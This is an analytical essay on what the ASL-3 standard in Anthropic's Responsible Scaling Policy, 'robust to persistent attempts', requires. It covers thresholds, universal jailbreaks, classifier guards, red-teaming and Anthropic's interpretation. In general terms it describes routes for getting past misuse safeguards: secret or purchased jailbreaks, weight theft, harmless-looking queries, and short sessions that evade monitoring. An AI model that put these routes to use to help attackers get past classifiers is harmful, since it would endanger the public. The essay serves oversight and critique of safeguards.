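# What "robust to persistent attempts" means as a standard for AI misuse safeguards

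## Where does the phrase come from, and what must a developer show?

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, publishes a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). In this voluntary policy, Anthropic commits to having certain protections in place before it trains or releases a model, depending on what the model can do. The policy deals with catastrophes, by which Anthropic (2023) meant events on the scale of thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it.

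In October 2024 Anthropic added a requirement to its policy that it would release a model with certain dangerous abilities only if safeguards made the model "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question". This wording applied to deployments from May 2025, when Claude Opus 4 became the first model released under it, until February 2026, when Anthropic replaced it in a comprehensive rewrite of the policy.

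### Thresholds and safeguards

A capability threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which a model needs stronger protections than it has. Anthropic sorts the protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that US laboratories follow when they handle dangerous organisms. Until May 2025, every Claude model ran under the baseline, ASL-2. The next level, ASL-3, has two standards. The ASL-3 Security Standard covers theft of a model's weights, the numerical parameters that would let a thief run the model without any protections. The ASL-3 Deployment Standard, which contains the phrase "robust to persistent attempts", covers misuse of the model through the product itself.

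The most important threshold here covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model crosses it when it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. This definition dates from October 2024. In March 2025, version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) labelled the threshold "CBRN-3" and added a higher one, CBRN-4, for models that could substantially help state weapons programmes.

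Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in force when Claude Opus 4 came out, contains the fuller definition. Anthropic compares what would-be attackers could achieve with full access to the model against what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023. The comparison assumes they have funding and up to a year, but no specialised expertise at the start. The wording differs slightly between the main text ("create/obtain and deploy") and the appendix ("obtaining, producing, or deploying"). Under the appendix's wording, significant help with one stage would be enough.

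Anthropic must apply the stronger protections unless it can show that a model is far enough below the threshold, even without proof that the model has crossed it. For example, Anthropic explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 and was applying it as a precaution.

### Jailbreaks and the defences against them

Developers train models like Claude to refuse dangerous requests. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets past the refusal. For example, if the model declines a request for help with a toxin and the person rewords it until the model answers, the wording that worked is a jailbreak.

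A universal jailbreak is one strategy that works on most of the harmful questions in a domain. The jailbreak in the example would be universal if the person could reuse the same approach for questions about materials, then production, then storage. This matters because building a weapon takes a long time. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic estimated that a non-expert would need dozens of queries over weeks or months, so a single answer would help much less than a method that keeps producing them.

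Classifier guards, a second line of defence, are separate AI systems that check the model's inputs and outputs and block exchanges they classify as dangerous. If a user persuades the model to start writing a weapons protocol, the guard checking the output might still cut the answer off.

In red-teaming, a developer authorises people to try to defeat its safeguards so that it can measure and improve them. Anthropic ran a public red-teaming challenge on an earlier set of classifiers. It invited participants to get a guarded model to answer all eight of its questions about chemical weapons, and graded the answers for correct detail.

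### The test of September 2023

The first RSP took effect on 19 September 2023, and its test was more concrete than the one that followed. Anthropic committed to have world-class experts work with prompt engineers (specialists in wording requests to a model) to attack the deployed system thoroughly. The system would pass if they could not extract information good enough, and often enough, to significantly enable catastrophic misuse. Anthropic expected the testing to take at least "many dozens of hours" for each topic area. The experts had to specialise in the threat being tested, which ruled out students and people with broad general knowledge. Testing had to cover at least extreme CBRN risks and cybersecurity.

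Anthropic also said it would promptly patch any jailbreak it learned of that could enable catastrophe. Its example of "promptly" was within half the time in which the harm could realistically occur. If an attacker needed ten weeks of help from the model, Anthropic would have five weeks to patch the jailbreak.

The words "adversarial testing by world-class red-teamers" come from the announcement Anthropic published with the policy, not from the policy itself. The announcement also set a different standard from the policy's detailed commitment, promising that Anthropic would not deploy a model that showed "any meaningful catastrophic misuse risk" under such testing. The policy's overview set a third standard, with no deployment until red-teaming "finds no risk of catastrophe". If a jailbreak gave an attacker modest help, the model would fail the overview's standard, might fail the announcement's,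 and could well meet the detailed commitment. The 2023 test was therefore fairly clear about who attacks and roughly for how long, but already loose about what counts as failing.

### The phrase and its seven criteria

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), version 2.0, took effect on 15 October 2024 and replaced that test with the new phrase. In the changelog, Anthropic described its revised ASL-3 requirements as "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused", and explained that it wanted to adapt its safeguards as its understanding of the risks improved. This is reasonable, because nobody in 2023 knew which defences would work two years later, and a fixed number of hours can become outdated as attackers get better tools. However, the change leaves outsiders with less to check.

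To show that its safeguards are robust to persistent attempts at misuse, Anthropic must satisfy seven criteria:

1. Threat modelling: make a compelling case that it has mapped the threats and the routes by which an adversary could misuse the system catastrophically, and revise the map over time.
2. Defence in depth: build a series of defensive layers, each of which can catch attempts that slip past the one before.
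3. Red-teaming: demonstrate that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get seriously dangerous help on a consistent basis.
4. Rapid remediation: show that it will find and fix jailbreaks and other bypasses fast enough to stop them from adding meaningfully to an adversary's power to do harm.
5. Monitoring: specify in advance what evidence would show that the system is operating within the accepted range of risk, and review its performance regularly.
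6. Trusted users: decide when vetted users may have a version with reduced safeguards, and show that other controls provide equivalent assurance.
7. Third-party environments: document how the model meets the other criteria when it runs on a partner's systems, which may have different safeguards.

Most items on this list are things to build, write down or keep under review. A company could do all of them diligently and still have safeguards that a moderately clever attacker could bypass. The criteria for red-teaming and rapid remediation instead set a result that the general-access system has to achieve. Any limits the text places on the phrase are in those two criteria, so their exact wording matters.

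### What the red-teaming criterion requires

Under the red-teaming criterion, Anthropic must show by testing that attackers with "realistic access levels and resources" would be "highly unlikely" to "consistently elicit" information from the model that would "greatly" increase their ability to cause a catastrophe beyond what they could do with "other available tools".

In 2023, the standard required that the experts testing the safeguards fail to break them. Now real attackers must be unlikely to succeed, and red-teaming only provides evidence about whether they would. Under the old detailed commitment, a model would have failed if an expert broke its safeguards after a month of full-time work and the information was dangerous enough. Under the new one, Anthropic can ask whether any realistic attacker would have had that month or that skill. In principle, a red team's failure also proves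 little if real attackers are better at breaking safeguards than the testers were.

"Realistic access levels and resources" excludes fanciful attackers, such as one with a private copy of the model, but does not define which attackers remain. The criterion covers "generally accessible systems", so ordinary accounts are clearly within it and special versions for trusted users are not. Resources could mean money, time, computing power or hired help, and Anthropic did not specify an amount for any of them. Anthropic wrote the CBRN-3 threshold's description of an attacker, with funding and up to a year, to measure how much a model helps someone who already has full access to it. It never stated that safeguards have to stop that same attacker.

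The criterion gives no number for "highly unlikely", and it is unclear whether the phrase applies to each attacker or to attackers as a group. If each attacker has a one in a hundred chance of success, any single attacker is unlikely to succeed, but if a hundred try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 per cent. A developer could therefore meet the standard for individual attackers while badly missing it for the group.

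The clearest limit is "consistently elicit", which means that a single lucky answer does not count against the safeguards. Anthropic did not specify how many answers, out of how many questions, would count as consistent.

The comparison with "other available tools" could greatly change how much a developer must show. If the tools include rival AI models, a developer's obligation shrinks whenever a competitor releases a capable, poorly guarded model. When Anthropic defined its safety levels in 2023, it excluded other companies' language models from the baseline to avoid a "race to the bottom". The 2024 threshold similarly uses the resources of 2023 as its baseline. The red-teaming criterion has no date or exclusion, although reading it alongside the threshold would supply both.

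### What the remediation criterion requires

The fourth criterion assumes that some attacks will work. Anthropic must show that it will identify and remedy "any compromises of the deployed system" promptly enough to prevent the system as a whole from "meaningfully increasing an adversary's ability to cause catastrophic harm".

This criterion is stricter in one respect than the 2023 commitment, which covered vulnerabilities that Anthropic had been told about, because Anthropic must now also find them. If someone discovers a jailbreak and keeps it private, and no monitoring system notices it, Anthropic fails this criterion however quickly it patches the jailbreaks it knows about. The harm threshold also looks stricter than the one in the red-teaming criterion, which concerns information that "greatly" increases an attacker's ability, while here a "meaningful" increase is already too much. The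 two criteria are in adjacent paragraphs, though Anthropic may not have intended the contrast.

In another respect the criterion is looser, because it no longer includes the example of half the time to harm. "Promptly enough" ties the deadline to the attacker's timetable, which is sensible because a fix that takes three weeks may be fast enough to stop a project that needs six months of guidance but not one that needs two days. But nobody can judge whether a repair is fast enough without knowing how long the attacker needs the model, and the policy doesn't estimate this.

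### What Anthropic left undefined

The policy's glossary defines neither "robust" nor "persistent", though it includes terms as basic as "evaluations" and "FLOPs" (a measure of computation). The closest thing to a definition is a 2023 footnote in which Anthropic divided non-state attackers into "persistent and opportunistic" ones and named hacker groups, terrorist groups and industrial spies as examples. On that reading, a persistent attacker picks a target and keeps trying. However, the 2024 phrase applies the word to attempts, so it could also cover a thousand casual users who each try once.

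The misuse standard also doesn't define how skilled the attacker is or list the groups it covers. The neighbouring Security Standard, which covers weight theft, does list the groups Anthropic aimed to stop, among them hacktivists, criminal gangs, terrorist organisations and corporate espionage teams. It also lists groups Anthropic did not aim to stop, including state programmes that specifically target the company and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources. A table elsewhere in the policy describes both standards as protection against "non-state adversaries", which presumably excludes governments. That still leaves everyone from a casual user to a well-funded terrorist group that employs a professional jailbreaker.

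Anthropic stated in a footnote to the red-teaming criterion that it was not attempting to specify the number of hours, the level of access or the "pass-fail criteria". It reasoned that a principled pass mark would depend on other things, such as how good its monitoring was and how fast it could respond to jailbreaks. This is reasonable, because safeguards that take 20 hours to break may be adequate if the developer notices every break within a day, and 200 hours may be too few if it never notices. Yet Anthropic wrote in the same document's changelog that for general-access systems "we still require passing intensive red-teaming", and it is hard to see what passing means without a pass mark. The closest thing to one is the "accepted risk range" in the monitoring criterion, but the policy does not state the range.

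Anthropic's staff write a Safeguards Report arguing that the safeguards meet the standard. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision. Before going ahead, they share that decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. If Anthropic cannot show that the safeguards meet the standard, it must restrict deployment or use interim measures that give the same level of assurance. The policy also requires a third-party review about once a year, which covers whether Anthropic followed its procedures but not whether the safeguards were good enough.

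When the policy is "unintentionally ambiguous", Anthropic follows the judgement of the same two officers and aims to clear up the ambiguity in the next update. It issued two updates before Claude Opus 4 came out. The second, on 14 May 2025, changed which company insiders the Security Standard had to guard against. The seven criteria for misuse did not change.

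## How did Anthropic interpret the phrase, and was its reading fair?

Anthropic first had to explain what "robust to persistent attempts" required when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In its Safeguards Report for the model, it interpreted the phrase to mean that it had to identify the most likely ways AI could help someone get and use a CBRN weapon, and put up significant obstacles to them.

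The policy supports part of this reading. Several of its criteria allow for some successful attacks, so Anthropic had good grounds for rejecting a standard of perfection. It had weaker grounds for treating "significant obstacles" as enough, because the red-teaming criterion requires more than that.

### The reading Anthropic adopted

Anthropic acknowledged that "there may be multiple ways to reasonably interpret" the standard and chose a "largely qualitative" interpretation. Under this interpretation, Anthropic must identify "the most salient and high-likelihood paths" by which AI could help individuals make or obtain CBRN weapons and deploy them, and place "significant obstacles" in those paths.

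This reading is stricter than the policy's own wording in one respect. Anthropic specified in a footnote that "harm" means the harm AI adds beyond what attackers could do with the tools of 2023. The red-teaming criterion lacks such a baseline date. With the date fixed, Anthropic cannot relax its safeguards whenever a competitor releases a poorly guarded model.

Anthropic also described and rejected two stricter readings. The first would require it to guard against every path to harm, including unlikely paths that are much harder to block. The second would require its safeguards to be 100 per cent effective against the paths it had identified.

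Both are extreme positions, and rejecting them leaves a wide range of standards. Anthropic explained why the standard is lower than perfection, but not how much lower. Suppose one set of safeguards stops 99 out of 100 capable attackers who each try for a month, and another adds a weekend of work for each attacker. Neither is perfect, and Anthropic could describe both as significant obstacles, but only the first is robust in any ordinary sense.

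### Do the reasons hold up?

One reason Anthropic gave for its reading was that nobody has solid real-world statistics on AI-assisted weapons attacks, so it could not confidently state the probability of one or the expected damage. Later experience supports this. Holden Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that more than nine months after activating ASL-3, Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite running a large randomised trial. Karnofsky works at Anthropic and helped write the Safeguards Report, though he was giving his own views.

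The lack of statistics is a good reason to express the standard in words, but it doesn't determine which words to use. The policy's red-teaming criterion already included "highly unlikely", which is just as qualitative as "significant obstacles" and considerably more demanding.

Anthropic argued that when it made the commitment, universal jailbreaks were widely accessible and almost anyone could use them, and that the standard was meant to solve that problem. This is plausible, and it fits the red-teaming criterion, which concerns attackers who "consistently elicit" dangerous information. But the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, which Anthropic reprinted in full, never mentions universal jailbreaks. They appear in the baseline ASL-2 standard, which already required a bug bounty (a programme that pays outsiders who report weaknesses) for them. A reader of the policy in October 2024 could have guessed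 that ASL-3 was about ending easy jailbreaks, but could equally have expected much more. Ending easy jailbreaks is also a modest goal if taken literally, since a jailbreak that takes an expert two days is no longer easy.

The argument from proportionality is weaker. Anthropic pointed out that the policy describes its approach to risk as "proportional" and "iterative", and concluded that it did not have to take very restrictive measures whose drawbacks outweighed their benefits. But the policy defines "proportional" as matching safeguards to a model's risks, with the most stringent protections for the most dangerous models. That definition explains why Claude Opus 4 needed stronger protection than its predecessors, but it doesn't specify how strong the protection must be.

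The policy gives the cost argument some support, because it describes Deployment Standards as striking a balance between beneficial use and the risk of catastrophic misuse. But Anthropic also wrote there that it had weighed risks and benefits when developing the standards, and that it believed the safeguards were "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". If Anthropic already counted the costs when it set the standard, it should be wary of counting them again when interpreting it, because the standard would then weaken whenever it proved expensive to meet.

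The word "iterative" raises a similar problem. In the policy, it means measuring models regularly, adjusting safeguards to match, and improving the framework over time. This supports fixing flaws after release, but it doesn't justify starting with weak safeguards.

Anthropic's best argument comes from the criteria, which together rule out the reading that safeguards must be 100 per cent effective. Rapid remediation means finding and fixing "any compromises of the deployed system", which would be a strange requirement if a single compromise meant failure. The monitoring criterion refers to an "accepted risk range", which would be pointless if the only acceptable risk were zero. Defence in depth likewise assumes that some attempts will get past the first layer.

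The remediation criterion also limits what a breach may lead to, by ruling out any meaningful increase in an attacker's ability to cause a catastrophe. The policy's summary describes the required safeguards as "intended to mitigate risk to acceptable levels". Anthropic's two-part reading contains no such limit. A significant obstacle can still leave an unacceptable risk, for example if the attackers are numerous or the weapon is unusually deadly.

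### From months of questions to universal jailbreaks

To decide which paths were most likely, Anthropic needed a theory of how AI would help an attacker. One part of the theory, which Anthropic called the uplift model, dealt with how much AI raises a person's chance of causing harm compared with using other tools, a gain known as uplift. Anthropic developed the theory with outside experts, including the consultancy Deloitte and the biosecurity company SecureBio, and drew on a workshop organised by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

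The uplift model assumes that the task is difficult. Anthropic described the processes involved as requiring a lot of knowledge and skill, prone to failure and often dependent on one or more bottleneck steps. A person with a science degree but no relevant experience would probably get stuck, ask for help, try again and then need help with a different problem. Anthropic therefore expected the most serious threats to take weeks or months and involve dozens of queries.

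The attack model follows from this and describes the kind of jailbreak that such a person would need. Anthropic specified that the jailbreak must be universal within the domain, to cover all those queries, and must preserve the model's capabilities, so that the answers remain specific, detailed, helpful and correct. Correctness presumably matters most for novices, who are least able to notice wrong answers. In one trial, novices using a jailbroken model planned no better than novices using only internet search.

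Anthropic calls a jailbreak with both properties a "highly effective universal jailbreak". The properties come in degrees, so there is no sharp line between jailbreaks that qualify and those that do not. For example, a method that works on 60 per cent of questions and makes the answers slightly vaguer might or might not qualify.

Long projects also give a defender more chances to notice. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, explained this part of the strategy in *Claude 4 You* (2025). He reasoned that if each step is somewhat unreliable and carries some chance of detection, an attacker who needs enough steps will probably get caught. Suppose, for illustration, that monitoring has a 5 per cent chance of catching each dangerous query, independently of the others. An attacker who needs three answers has about an 86 per cent chance of going undetected (0.95³), while one who needs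 forty has about a 13 per cent chance (0.95⁴⁰). The assumption of independence favours the defender, because a jailbreak that hides one query from the monitors may well hide the next forty.

The reasoning depends heavily on its first step, the assumption that attackers need months of help. If they don't, they do not need a universal jailbreak, and monitoring has fewer chances to catch them. Anthropic acknowledged that a novice could use the model briefly to produce a good plan, then carry it out over several months without any AI. It was "not in a position to have a confident view" of how likely this was. But it thought that anyone with months to spend would be far more likely to benefit from continuing advice, so it "provisionally excluded" short interactions from its main analysis.

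That is a sensible guess about how most people would behave, but the safeguards themselves may change what attackers find most useful. If long conversations become risky and short ones remain easy, a careful attacker has a reason to ask for the plan and then end the conversation.

### Seven ways to get help

Under these assumptions, Anthropic considered seven ways a threat actor (a person or group trying to use the model to cause serious harm) might get persistent help. It gave a verdict on each.

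| How the attacker gets help | Anthropic's verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Uses a highly effective universal jailbreak that anyone can find online | The most important threat, but greatly reduced | Such jailbreaks are hard to find, and Anthropic expects to notice and fix them quickly |
| 2. Discovers a secret one personally | Unlikely | The attacker would have to find it well before bug bounty participants and other testers do |
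| 3. Gets a secret one from someone else, for example on a black market | Unlikely | The seller would have to keep it from Anthropic, and the buyer would risk detection |
| 4. Exploits an exemption for trusted users | Unlikely | Anthropic vets and monitors these users and watches for leaked access keys |
| 5. Steals the model's weights | Very challenging for the vast majority of attackers | ASL-3 security controls |
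| 6. Uses an unguarded copy that another thief has made widely available | Unlikely | Theft is difficult, and Anthropic would probably notice the copy and try to shut it down |
| 7. Gets significant help without any of these, for example through harmless-looking questions | Unlikely | Anthropic designed its classifiers to block this |

Anthropic focused mostly on the first route. Its most specific prediction was that such jailbreaks would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. Without classifier guards, attackers could easily use this route. Anthropic noted that effective universal jailbreaks for most AI models of the time were public and widely known.

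The case against the second route depends on someone else, such as a bug bounty participant, finding the attacker's method first so that Anthropic can block it. But if many different methods work, participants might report twenty and never find the attacker's. Anthropic had a partial answer, because it had found that training a classifier on known attacks also helps against new ones. In one test, it trained a classifier on variations of attacks from the first half of a red-teaming exercise, and the success rate of attacks from the second half fell from 11 per cent to 0.53 per cent. This is encouraging, but both halves came from the same exercise, and an attacker working alone might try something quite different.

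The third route depends on money, because a person who finds a universal jailbreak can report it for a reward or sell it. The bounty at the time paid between $1,500 and $26,000, and Anthropic recognised that the programme could lose its effect if universal jailbreaks were worth more than that. It planned to have threat-intelligence firms look for evidence that they were being sold.

Anthropic's conclusion about the seventh route has the weakest support. The company considered this route unlikely because it had designed the classifiers to block attempts to get harmful help through harmless-looking questions. That intention is not evidence that the classifiers work, and such attempts are hard for any classifier to identify because students and vaccine researchers ask the same questions.

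Anthropic judged the seven routes one at a time and never estimated the chance that at least one of them would work. It also used "unlikely" throughout the Safeguards Report, writing "highly unlikely" only when quoting the policy. The policy's red-teaming criterion requires that attackers be "highly unlikely" to get dangerous information consistently. Leaving out "highly" may be only a drafting habit, but "unlikely" is a weaker requirement.

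### What Anthropic did not promise

Anthropic acknowledged that its protection was weaker against threats that require relatively little guidance and against threats based on approaches to CBRN weapons other than the ones it had focused on. It considered both less likely than its main threats but said it was uncertain about this ranking. Under its reading, it did not need "strong assurance" against either.

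For short interactions, the policy partly supports Anthropic's reading. "Consistently elicit" excludes a single lucky answer, and Anthropic's launch announcement said the new measures did not aim to stop people from extracting single, commonly available facts. The announcement also excluded non-universal jailbreaks, which goes further than the policy's wording. Someone who reliably gets ten detailed answers about one difficult step, using a method that works only for that step, has consistently elicited information in any normal sense.

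This matters because, under the wording in the policy's appendix, a model can cross the capability threshold by helping with only one stage. The uplift model mostly describes a novice who needs help with the whole process. A small group that is stuck on only one stage might need far fewer than dozens of queries.

The limit on weapon types is harder to reconcile with the policy. Anthropic had called its classifier guards "central" to its ASL-3 deployment protections, but it disclosed in a footnote that they would at first cover only biological weapons, though it was considering expanding them to some other CBRN threats. The threshold also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and nothing in the standard allows a developer to protect against one of the four and postpone the others. Anthropic's reading allows this because it requires obstacles only on the most likely paths. If biological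 weapons do account for most of the risk, starting there was a good use of effort, but it left the work incomplete.

Mowshowitz reported that FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests AI safeguards, had found a simple universal jailbreak in an early six-hour test, and quoted its chief executive, Adam Gleave, on how little trouble the filters had caused. The test concerned a chemical weapon, which the classifiers did not yet cover. On Anthropic's reading, the result is therefore little evidence of whether the company met the standard, but on the policy's wording it is evidence of a gap, because chemical weapons are part of the capability that the safeguards had to protect.

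### Is a significant obstacle enough?

Mowshowitz was blunt about the gap between the phrase and the practice, writing that the point of ASL-3 "is not to actually stop a sufficiently determined attacker". He thought the aim was to make jailbreaking harder to do and easier to detect, and to improve from there. He meant this mainly as a description. He praised Anthropic for activating ASL-3 without waiting for proof of danger. He worried that the defences were "not that robust" but thought they would probably be good enough for now.

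Still, if Mowshowitz is right, the phrase overstates what the safeguards were meant to do, because a determined attacker is much the same as a persistent one. Anthropic could reply that he was thinking of exceptional people. His example was Pliny, a well-known pseudonymous jailbreaker, and the red-teaming criterion covers only attackers with realistic access and resources. That reply would be stronger if Anthropic had said whether a realistic attacker might have Pliny's skills or be able to hire someone with them.

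Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, was more favourable in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025). He wrote that Anthropic had published a reasonable plan and "decent evidence" that its safeguards were pretty robust. He did not think this amounted to a full, valid safety case, meaning a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. He rated Anthropic's disclosures well above those of Google DeepMind, which had published almost nothing about its safeguards. He criticised the evidence as incomplete but did not discuss how Anthropic interpreted the phrase.

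The policy's structure supports the objection that "significant obstacles" is too weak. Anthropic wrote that to show its safeguards were robust, it "will need to satisfy the following criteria", and one of these is the red-teaming criterion, which requires showing that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to succeed. Anthropic would still have to meet that criterion even if "significant obstacles" were a fair summary of the headline phrase.

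Anthropic might answer that large enough obstacles make success highly unlikely. That is true, but whether an obstacle is large enough depends on the attacker's resources. Anthropic concluded that its real-time defences "substantially increase the time and skill required" to get harmful information. To conclude from this that success is "highly unlikely", it would also need to say how much time and skill attackers are likely to have, and it did not.

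Karnofsky's account, though it comes from inside the company, suggests that Anthropic's reading still required substantial work. He believes that Anthropic would not have become as resistant to jailbreaks without something very much like the RSP. Teams across the company had to build the classifiers into their products, keep them running cheaply, deal with complaints from blocked customers and decide who deserved an exemption. Afterwards, staff considering a change to the safeguards would often point out that they would have to explain it in the next update of the Safeguards Report. Karnofsky was uncertain whether the goal had been worth the effort.

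### Can a company interpret its own standard?

Anthropic published its interpretation seven months after the phrase became public, in the same document where it concluded that it had met the standard. By then the company knew how its safeguards had performed in testing. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Anthropic built the safeguards to meet this interpretation or chose the interpretation afterward to suit them. Anthropic could have avoided this doubt by publishing the interpretation before the results.

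Karnofsky described the pressure that self-assessment creates. While Anthropic was preparing for the next level, ASL-4, he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that its models lacked the relevant capabilities or that its safeguards were on track. He did not think the company had made any unreasonable decisions as a result. Failure at ASL-4 could have meant pausing development. Anthropic had a milder version of the same incentive in May 2025, when finding that its safeguards fell short would have restricted the release of its best model.

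Anthropic could have argued that Claude Opus 4 did not need ASL-3 at all, since it had not established that the model did. It applied ASL-3 anyway, which is a good reason to doubt that it chose its reading for convenience. Mowshowitz considered this decision the real test of whether the company would follow the spirit of its policy, and concluded that it had passed.

Mowshowitz was much more critical of how Anthropic treated the neighbouring Security Standard. Anthropic's amendment of 14 May 2025, shortly before the launch, specified that the security measures did not have to stop company insiders with access to the systems that process model weights. Mowshowitz called the timing "dangerously bad form" because it looked as though Anthropic would otherwise have missed its own deadline. Stein-Perlman presumed that this was the reason for the amendment. Karnofsky said instead that people had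 disagreed about what the Security Standard meant. Some believed that even sophisticated technical employees with authorised access should be unable to steal the weights, which Karnofsky considered unrealistic in the time available, while others had always had a lower bar in mind.

A similar dispute arose over what Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed it to do about ASL-4. In 2023 Anthropic committed to writing its ASL-4 measures before it reached ASL-3. When it activated ASL-3, the policy said only that a future update would detail the ASL-4 standards. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* (2025), a journalist's article, raised the possibility that the company had abandoned one of its earliest promises. A later correction acknowledged that Anthropic had discussed the change in a marked-up copy of the policy linked from its website.

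In both of these cases Anthropic changed the text, so anyone could compare the versions and complain. For misuse, it kept the wording and explained how it interpreted it. The disadvantage for the public is that someone who read only the policy would still have believed that the standard was "robust". But Anthropic did more than it had to by publishing the explanation, labelling it as an interpretation and describing the alternatives.

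The policy lets the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer settle "unintentionally ambiguous" passages. It is doubtful that this power covers the pass mark for red-teaming, which Anthropic had left open on purpose, but somebody had to settle it before the launch, and the policy named nobody else.

Another complaint is that the September 2023 test looked stricter, and it did, particularly the announcement's bar of no meaningful misuse risk. Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, along with ways to fix them all. Under the 2023 promise, it would have had to argue that these jailbreaks revealed no meaningful risk, perhaps because most produced badly degraded answers. But Anthropic had openly replaced that test in October 2024. The comparison is a fair criticism of the 2024 revision, but it cannot show that Anthropic misread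 the words in force in 2025. It does show how far the policy had moved from its first version, in which Anthropic said it wanted to establish "clear expectations and accountability".

### Threat models that outsiders cannot check

The first of the seven criteria requires Anthropic to make "a compelling case" that it has mapped the threats well enough. In the appendix where it matched each criterion with its evidence, Anthropic wrote only that the details of its threat models were internal. It explained elsewhere that it was withholding specifics to avoid making misuse attempts more likely.

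This concern is legitimate, because a list of the most promising routes to a biological weapon, ranked by how much an AI model would help with each, would help people trying to build one. Mowshowitz found some of Anthropic's priorities odd but accepted the secrecy, remarking that this is how security works.

Some of what Anthropic withheld seems much less dangerous, though. Its whole argument depends on the assumption that attackers need weeks or months of help. Anthropic published this assumption and named some of the experts it consulted, but it did not report how confident they were, whether any disagreed or what evidence they relied on. A statement that nine of twelve specialists agreed, for example, would not help anyone make a weapon. Anthropic could also have given outside reviewers confidential access to the full analysis and let them publish their conclusions. The policy did not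 require this for threat models, so the main objection is that the public cannot judge whether Anthropic's case is compelling, not that Anthropic broke a rule.

Secrecy also makes it harder to tell when the safeguards no longer meet the standard as Anthropic reads it. Anthropic promised to watch for changes in its assumptions, including how long an attacker needs access to the model and how many potential attackers there are. If it learned of a change that could materially weaken its argument, the Responsible Scaling Officer would investigate and take corrective action within 30 days. But Anthropic set no level at which an assumption would count as false, and it described its possible responses, such as stronger classifiers or larger bounties, as "potential courses of action rather than commitments". An outsider who learned that attackers now need only a week of help still could not tell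 whether the safeguards were robust on Anthropic's reading.

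## Which attackers must the safeguards stop?

Whether an obstacle is significant depends on who has to get past it. Attackers differ in what they know about the weapon, how good they are at jailbreaking, how much money and help they have, and what access they have to the model. These attributes vary separately. A virologist may never have tried to jailbreak a model, and someone who knows nothing about biology or jailbreaking may have the money to hire people who do. Access ranges from an ordinary account, through the exemptions Anthropic gives to vetted customers, to a stolen copy of the model's weights.

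The word "persistent" settles none of this, since it fits a stubborn undergraduate as well as a government laboratory.

### Novices in biology, experts in jailbreaking

The capability threshold describes a weapons novice with only a basic technical background. Anthropic chose this profile because so many people fit it, explaining that a model past the threshold "could greatly increase the number of actors who could cause this sort of damage". The threshold does not consider jailbreaking skill because it assumes full access to the model.

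The evidence that the safeguards work comes from tests by a different kind of person than the attackers they must stop. In the public challenge on chemical weapons questions, 339 participants got past the classifiers on the first question, and only four of them went on to answer all eight. Anthropic concluded that finding a universal jailbreak takes substantial effort from "skilled red teamers". For the bug bounty on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic invited applications from people with experience in red-teaming or finding jailbreaks in language models.

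Testing with experts is sensible, since a defence that stops them will stop most other people. But even if experts struggle, it doesn't follow that novices will almost always fail. The novices described in the threshold lack knowledge of biology, but they may be skilled at jailbreaking or get help from someone who is. Anthropic did not state the inference from experts to novices this baldly, and it also counted on bounty hunters finding jailbreaks first.

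### Does one kind of ignorance imply the other?

Attackers who know little biology may find it harder to improve a jailbreak, because they have to judge whether the answers it produces are any good. Participants in the public challenge got this information from an automatic grader, and those who succeeded on the sixth question needed at least 40 rounds of its feedback. A real attacker has no grader, and one who knows little biology may not notice that an answer is vague or wrong.

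Novices also seem bad at getting the most out of a model. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 biology novices difficult questions and computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity, some with AI models and some with only the internet. Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. But the models often scored higher alone than the novices did using them, which suggests that the novices prompted them poorly or ignored good answers.

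The same study also has the best evidence against the inference. Zhang and colleagues classed participants as novices by their background in biology, but the group ranged from science students to expert red-teamers, and some had experience in prompt engineering. The researchers thus had no trouble recruiting people who were novices in biology but practised at prompting.

The study does not establish that the ASL-3 safeguards hardly hinder misuse in realistic conditions, though the researchers drew that conclusion about current safeguards in general. They based it on the finding that 89.6 per cent of participants with AI access gave no sign of difficulty in getting past the models' safeguards. That figure comes from an automated analysis of what participants wrote, so it counts people who mentioned no problem, whether or not they had defeated a safeguard. The tasks came from benchmarks of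 dual-use biology (work that could be used for good or harm), and a model may answer many of them without any jailbreak. Only 11 per cent of participants used Claude Opus 4, which came out halfway through the study. Before releasing that model, Anthropic found that its classifiers blocked 72.3 per cent of the items in one of those benchmarks, a set of virology questions.

The study does show that a single model's refusal may matter little. Participants could switch between several companies' models, and Zhang and colleagues observed that an outright refusal may prompt a determined user to look for another way. Anthropic controls only its own models, but an attacker can also use every other model on the market.

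### Borrowed skill

A biology novice who can't jailbreak a model could still copy a published method, buy a secret one or hire someone to develop one. Anthropic thought purchases unlikely, partly because all of a seller's customers would have to keep the method secret. Secrecy is less of a problem for a hired jailbreaker, who has only one client. But the jailbreaker would have to find a method before the bounty hunters did and be willing to help with a biological weapon.

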